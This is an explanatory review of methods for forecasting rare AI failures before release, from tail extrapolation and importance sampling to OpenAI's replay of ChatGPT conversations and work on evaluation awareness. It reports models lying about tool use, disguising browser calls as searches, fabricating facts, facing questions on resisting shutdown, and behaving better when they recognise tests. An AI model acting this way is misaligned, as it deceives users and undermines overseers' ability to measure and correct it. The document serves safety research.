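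The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last row comes from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

| Quantity forecast | Setting | Error, tail line | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Misuse; tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Misuse; tests of 100 to 1,000 queries | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
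| Chance of at least one harmful output | Misuse; tests of 1,000 queries, deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | Multiple-choice questions; tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the misuse experiment, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes in the first row of the table, the figure was 72 percent. Forecasts from the tail line were too low 34 percent of the time, and those from the log-normal method 72 percent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

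An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, although 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice. The probabilities in the experiment range down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody would make a different decision because a risk was 10⁻²⁵ rather than 10⁻³⁰. The average error was below 0.02 when measured as a plain difference between probabilities.

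The misuse experiment is also somewhat artificial. For most of it, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, a calculation that takes a single pass through the model. A real answer could give the same information in many other words, so they also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term. The average error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a deployment query did, the method correctly forecast a probability above 0.5 three times out of four. This is better evidence for the method than the main experiment, though it covers at most 10,000 queries.

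The experiment on misaligned choices did not involve an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that fit a model to a job such as medical or legal assistant. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist being shut down. The forecasts were accurate, but they caution that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

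None of these tests reaches the scale at which companies deploy models. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries span one power of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a billion queries extends the line by six more powers of ten.

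### Why the forecasts go wrong

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the error of these forecasts into parts. One part pushes the forecast upward for almost any realistic choice of test size and deployment size, largely because the ten highest scores are scattered by chance. This scatter flattens the line fitted to them, and a flatter line reaches the required rarity at too high a score. In the worked example, where the deployment is a hundred times the size of the test, a typical forecast from 1,000 queries would put the top 1-in-100,000 input near p = 0.05 instead of 0.02, even if the true tail were perfectly straight.

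This bias makes forecasts too high, which is the safer direction, and is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time. The error also depends on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The danger arises when a test misses a whole cluster of failures. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that the model cannot resist. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary queries, and no statistical correction can help, because the test data contain no examples of the trick. The cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a failure of this kind, because tests of one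 agent at a time could not have included it.

Forecast errors also vary on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, using measures such as the length and toxicity of an answer. In one comparison, they forecast from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. The forecasts were too high for most measures but too low for one, and the size of the error varied widely. A correction that improves the forecast for one kind of failure may therefore make the forecast for another worse.

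### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each step, they randomly split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast failures in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. When they tried a simple version of this, the model became more predictable by failing more often, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on an input.

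In one of the two experiments, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret. Most prompts use ordinary tricks to extract it, but about 0.3 percent contain strings that an algorithm has optimised against this model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains a few. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Training the model directly not to leak made it equally safe, but cut the forecast error less than 20-fold and changed the model's ordinary behaviour far more.

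The other experiment uses a program that finds its way across a small grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15 percent of the grids are full of traps. The method cut the squared error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold cut from ordinary training to perform well. The method did better only when the researchers also applied a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, which brought the cuts to 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

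The benefit was much smaller in a larger language model, Qwen3-8B. In a trial with three runs, the forecast error shrank only 1.4-fold, partly because the forecasts were already better before training. A more basic limit is that the final test used the same kinds of attack as the training pool, with only the passwords changed. The experiment shows that developers can make a known but rare kind of failure easier to forecast, but it doesn't show that they can do the same for unknown kinds.

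### Making rare failures common

For a single input, a tester can estimate how often a rare failure occurs by sampling answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often. The standard technique is importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the altered model does so half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely under the altered model. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would usually contain no failures.

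Angell and colleagues create the altered model by changing the original model's internal activity as it writes. They measure the average difference in this activity between safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference. If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore mix the two models' probabilities, or let the altered model write only the start of an answer and the original model finish it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

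The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model guarantees this in theory. In practice, if the original has a way of failing that the altered model almost never shows, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of the error. Schwarzer and Niekum object that building a good altered model requires much of the knowledge about failures that the method is supposed to supply. They add that the method produces many failures during testing, which may be unacceptable if the failures do real damage. This is hardly a concern for text that nobody reads, but it would be for an agent with access to real systems.

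Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question, even without intending to attack the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the probability for another. To account for this, they measure many questions and use extreme value theory to estimate the average and worst risk on new ones. Importance sampling thus supplies the elicitation probabilities needed for an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

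In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model fails by testing blends of it with a less safe version. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each token, they blend the two models' raw scores for the possible next tokens, in proportions set by a number α that runs from 0 (the unsafe copy) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count, then extend the trend to α = 1. For example, if compliance were 10 percent at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the estimate for the original model would be 1 in 100,000.

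The trend has only been observed to be a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it may break down elsewhere. They tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. But this test only measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method beat importance sampling, but the version they tested drew samples directly from the unsafe copy, without the refinements that Angell and colleagues used.

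Another approach samples from the original model without altering it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to shift computation towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. In methods of this type, copies of an unfinished answer share its original weight, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives, on both small and large models. The method depends on recognising early that an answer is likely to fail, which should be easier when it starts by agreeing to a harmful request than when it goes wrong in its last line.

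### Borrowing from physics

Physicists and chemists have long used special techniques to simulate events that are too rare to wait for, such as a molecule changing shape. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts these techniques to text. The researchers choose a numerical property of an answer, such as how hard it is to read, and look for answers with extreme values of it. They take a finished answer, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending, then keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme values. They repeat this with several strengths of preference and combine the results, correcting for each preference, to estimate how likely the original model is to produce such answers.

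Dorman and colleagues demonstrated this on a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often it would produce text that is very difficult to read. According to the conference's lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, which is too rare to check by direct sampling. The summary also suggests that developers and regulators could use the method to evaluate safety at the scale of deployment, which goes well beyond the demonstration. The researchers chose readability partly because testing it doesn't require the specialist knowledge that a safety test would. Reading difficulty also increases gradually, so the search can follow it step by step. Many safety failures have no obvious equivalent, since a refusal does not turn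 into a working recipe by becoming gradually more dangerous.

### Estimating without a failing input

All of these methods observe the failure somewhere, or at least measure how likely the model is to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is more ambitious. It proposes calculating the probability of a catastrophic output from the model's structure, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

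The calculation starts with a probability distribution over possible inputs. It then approximates the distribution of activity those inputs produce in each layer of the network in turn, through to the output. The last step estimates the probability that a second network, the catastrophe detector, will classify the output as catastrophic. The simplest version models the activity in each layer with a multivariate normal distribution.

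The centre gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. If each is active 1 percent of the time and they are independent, the probability of an alarm is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one cause activated all 20 together, the probability would be 1 in 100. An error that barely affects the description of typical inputs could therefore change the estimate by 38 powers of ten. The centre considers it a major open problem that such descriptions focus on typical behaviour.

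The programme is appealing because it might detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, so it would have a higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless model, even if ordinary testing never caught it. But the centre does not yet know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector, and in its experiments up to 2024 its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

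### Attackers who adapt

The methods differ in what they assume about the model.

| Method | What it requires | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probabilities for a sample of queries | The test includes every important cluster of failures, and the tail is close to a straight line |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | A less safe version, and the probabilities both models give to each answer | The less safe version readily shows every way in which the original fails |
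| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version to blend with the original | The trend in failures continues unchanged up to the original model |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | A way to compare unfinished answers | Answers that will fail look different before they are complete |
| Biased sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | A numerical property that marks the failure | The search reaches all the important kinds of extreme output |
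| Modelling the network's activity (Alignment Research Center) | Access to the network's internals and a catastrophe detector | The simplified description stays accurate for very unusual inputs |

To estimate the failure rate after release from any of these results, a developer also has to assume that the inputs will keep coming from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption by reusing attacks that succeed.

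In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries had a 2 percent chance of causing a failure. If each query arrives once, that query adds little to the total. But an attacker who finds it can send it 100 times, which gives an 87 percent chance of at least one failure. If the attacker publishes it, its share of all queries may rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The failure rate then rises because the worst query is sent more often, even though every elicitation probability is unchanged.

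Attackers also write queries that the original source would never have produced, and a line fitted to the old queries gives no information about those. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their claims to attackers who do not adapt. One of their experiments shows how much the source of the queries matters. With a fixed budget, a tester could have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the attacks or have the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku write more of them. The researchers used forecasts to choose the model that would produce the single most effective query. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed more than a hundredfold, they chose correctly 79 percent of the time. These forecasts still required measuring each source separately, which a developer cannot do for attacks that nobody has invented.

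The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the whole process of searching for attacks as the distribution. The developer would then estimate how likely a team of testers is to find a catastrophic input, even if the team has so far found none. The estimate accounts for attackers who adapt, as long as they search in the same way as the testers and with no more effort. The centre warns that users may put more resources into the search than the developer did.

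Developers could also keep updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues propose measuring elicitation probabilities on incoming queries and using the highest values to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. If attackers gradually improve a technique, the rising values could give a warning before the first successful attack, but there would be no warning of an attack that works the first time anyone tries it.

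## Replaying real conversations with the new model

A company with a popular chatbot can use records of people's conversations with its previous model as test inputs, instead of inventing inputs that resemble real use. In deployment simulation, the company has a new model answer those conversations before release and counts the failures. Williams and colleagues used conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series to forecast failure rates for three of them, then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured in real use.

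### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close to the real product as the developer can make them.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
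4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions for each grader and counts the responses that the graders flag. The share flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form and then asked a follow-up question. The researchers would keep both questions and the first answer, and have GPT-5.4 answer the follow-up. If a grader found invented facts in 400 of 200,000 such answers, the researchers would forecast a rate of 200 per 100,000 answers.

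The new model writes only one response per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how the user would react and where the conversation would go next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded conversations with business customers, OpenAI staff, and outside software that runs on OpenAI's models, as well as any with a file attached. The main results therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attachments. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

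For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know whether each kind of failure will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests for harmful content with "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. These prompts test performance on hard cases but greatly overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to about 18 percent of the challenging prompts on harassment. Deployment simulation estimated the rate in ordinary use at about 0.056 percent of responses, roughly 300 times lower.

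The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes OpenAI's growing attention to ordinary use, arguing that hateful statements obtained by trickery matter little if hateful output is rare in practice. That is reasonable for hateful statements but not for instructions to make a nerve agent, where a single success could be a disaster. OpenAI still tests both ordinary use and attempts to trick the model.

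Williams and colleagues focus on cases where the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across all categories, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes 84 percent of the time. In the nine categories of harmful content that have challenging prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the challenging prompts were right 54 percent of the time.

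The last two percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. This is a weakness of a small test set. In the 10 cases where both methods made a prediction, the simulation got 9 right and the prompts 7, a narrower gap. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

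A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it cannot tell which predictions to trust more.

### Predicting the rate

Across the three models and 20 categories, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big as the median.

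The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real use, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. Any method that predicts higher rates for the common failures will therefore produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's real rates, with nearly the same median error.

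The table shows four of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by four of the worse ones. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
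| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5 percent. A forecast of no change would have missed the increase.

Overall, though, the simulation did not beat that assumption. Williams and colleagues had said in advance they would score each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The test of whether it was better gave p = 0.66, meaning if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

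The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change mainly where rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. For a release decision, the simulation's reliability when it predicts a big change matters more. In eight categories, its forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose although the simulation had predicted a clear drop.

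Some of these mistakes come from comparing a simulated rate with a real one. If the simulation underestimates the rate for every model, the new model will look better than the old one even if nothing has changed. To avoid this when predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, Williams and colleagues compare the two models' simulated rates, so that any bias common to both cancels out.

### Forecasts made after release

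The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day, so the team could not have adjusted the April forecasts to fit them. However, those forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

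The March forecasts better show what OpenAI could have learned from the method in time, and they did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or estimates from challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts appeared to beat the challenging-prompt estimates convincingly (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, however, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated those estimates, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They do not count this result as confirmation. They also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

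### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This does little harm in itself, but it is deceptive, and nobody had listed it as a category in advance. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during the period they studied.

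The researchers find that their automated audit would have caught this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. This is evidence that replaying old conversations can reveal a kind of failure that the originals don't contain. The evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur more often than about 3 times in 100,000 responses, and an audit of real conversations found none. The threshold comes from the sample size. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown kinds at that rate, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the audit notices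 every kind that appears at least ten times, which is the hardest part to verify.

The simulation was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking. It forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Sampling error cannot explain the gap. If the team replayed all of its roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to three or four.

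To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment. They also compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The model and environment were the same in both, so any difference had to come from a change in what people were asking.

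The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment error and the remaining error multiply, so of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the software they used to run the model differed from the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. The two errors can also partly cancel when they are in opposite directions, so a forecast can be accurate by luck, and fixing only the environment could make some forecasts worse.

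### Rates that change during a deployment

Even a perfect simulation would have trouble predicting a single failure rate, because the rate changes while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates during the earlier deployments and found that, in the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. The largest changes, however, tended to come with a new model.

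Some of this variation comes from changes OpenAI makes while a model is in use, such as updates to the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives its models. A developer that sees a rate double after a release therefore cannot assume that the new model caused the increase.

Timing also affects the forecast. The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered days 7 to 21 after release, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the rate three months later. The researchers sampled past conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

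### Errors by the grader

All of these rates depend on graders. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to label the responses, and when a failure is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the grader's false alarm rate is small.

Suppose 2 of 100,000 responses are true failures, and the grader catches both but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the acceptable responses. It will flag about 102 responses, of which 100 are false alarms, so the measured failure rate will be about 50 times the true rate.

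Changes in the true rate will also be hard to see. If it tripled from 2 to 6 per 100,000, the measured rate would rise only from 102 to 106. In a sample of 200,000 responses, flags would rise from about 204 to 212, but chance alone often moves such a count by 14 or more.

The developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.09 percent when it was really 0.1 percent, it would estimate 12 failures per 100,000 responses instead of 2. A better solution is to have people read the flagged responses, which is practical when there are about 200 of them. But this won't find failures that the grader missed, because nobody reads the responses it didn't flag.

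In some categories, the false-alarm rate of OpenAI's graders must be well below 0.1 percent. The extremism grader flagged fewer than 1 in 100,000 of GPT-5.2's real responses, so its false-alarm rate on them cannot have been higher than that. The graders may be less accurate in other categories. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 scored badly on challenging prompts about hate because of requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads graders to report fabricated facts where there are none.

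Checking a forecast after release may not reveal such mistakes. Williams and colleagues use the same graders on simulated and real conversations, so if a grader wrongly flags translations in both, the forecast will match the outcome even though both are wrong. The correlation of 0.91 measures how well the simulation predicts what the graders will flag, which may differ from how often the model will fail.

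New kinds of failure are even harder to grade. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. To simulate a new kind of misbehaviour, the company removed one known kind at a time from the monitor's instructions and had it re-rate examples of that kind. Of the transcripts originally rated 3, 95 percent still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3, so human reviewers would probably have missed many of them. OpenAI is adding checks that send unusual cases with lower ratings to human reviewers.

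### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs and contact other computers. The developer usually cannot recreate all those systems as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

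Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the result that the command would plausibly have produced. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents running on GPT-5.4, and gave the imitating model four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command can return its original result, including any error message;
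- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that don't need outside systems;
- a database of past commands and their results;
- access to network services that lets it read information but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. The simulated version passed as real 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent of the time with all four kinds of help. A rate of 50 percent would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool results, so it may have overlooked flaws that another model or a person would notice.

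A more direct check compares failure rates. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past work with simulated tools, its rates of misalignment were close to those in the real work. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives the forecast but not the outcome. In the simulation results OpenAI published when it released GPT-5.5, the new model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor, such as starting to make changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01 percent of cases, and neither reached severity 4.

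OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be a real improvement, but OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If the monitor relies on reading the model's reasoning, it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, which would explain some of the drop in flags.

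The record of the original task is least useful for simulating tools when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is also when a new kind of failure is most likely.

### Audits with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's study because ChatGPT conversations are private. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, is a possible substitute. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

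Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how common a failure is, but not to reliably detect a modest difference between two models.

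In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations predate that model by more than a year. Evidently, replaying old conversations can reveal new failures if the behaviour comes from the new model.

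Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Raw errors for these failures were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat conversations are a poor match for agents' work. About two-thirds of those in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting.

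Outside auditors also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning contained doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether any of the model's behaviour was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to look for serious misalignment. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models.

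This agreement is surprising, since WildChat consists of everyday conversations and Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may indicate more serious tendencies, or that common, minor failures largely determine Petri's overall scores too. They do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may judge other OpenAI models too favourably. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out this bias.

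### New tools and new uses

Recorded conversations show what people asked the old model to do, so they contain no examples of people using a tool introduced with the new model. Suppose that the new model fails in 10 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and in 200 of every 100,000 that use the new tool, and that 5 percent of conversations after release use the tool. Replaying old conversations would correctly forecast 10 failures per 100,000 ordinary conversations, but the overall rate after release would be 19.5 per 100,000. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would give the same forecast, because none of them use the tool.

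People may also use a better model differently even if its tools stay the same. Someone who stopped asking GPT-5.2 to analyse long contracts because it did so badly may try again with its successor. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The finding that changed conversations caused an error of at most about 2.5 comes from one pair of fairly similar models, and the error could be much larger for a model that can do a new kind of work.

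A developer could reduce this problem by first giving a new tool to a small group of users, then using later versions of the model to replay their conversations. Early users may not be typical, but their conversations would include the tool.

Rare failures in familiar kinds of conversation are an easier problem, because the relevant conversations may already be in the records. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does with answers. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth testing.

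Companies can also benefit from simulation without relying on the failure rates it produces. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. Nubank uses the simulation to find and fix such problems, but bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

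## Models that behave differently when tested

A failure rate from tests predicts the rate in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness casts doubt on this assumption. The term can mean that a model can identify tests when asked, that it writes unprompted in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, or that it behaves differently as a result. Only the change in behaviour biases the failure rate directly, because a model that recognises every test but behaves as it otherwise would still gives an accurate measurement.

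A model can also behave differently in tests and in use without recognising that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that superficial formatting can shift a model's answers. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A test written entirely in questions could therefore give the wrong sycophancy rate for users who make statements.

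### How recognition distorts a measured rate

Suppose two models each fail in about 100 of every 10,000 conversations with users, but never fail when they recognise a test. The older model recognises half of the tests, so it fails in about 50 of every 10,000 test conversations. The newer model recognises 95 percent of them, so it fails in about 5. The developer will conclude that the newer model is ten times safer, even though both fail equally often with users.

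Discarding the conversations in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. If the successor mentions the test in a fifth of the conversations it recognises as tests, the developer discards 1,900 conversations and finds 5 failures in the other 8,100. The estimate is then about 6 per 10,000, about a sixteenth of the true rate.

### How often models recognise tests

In the early study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

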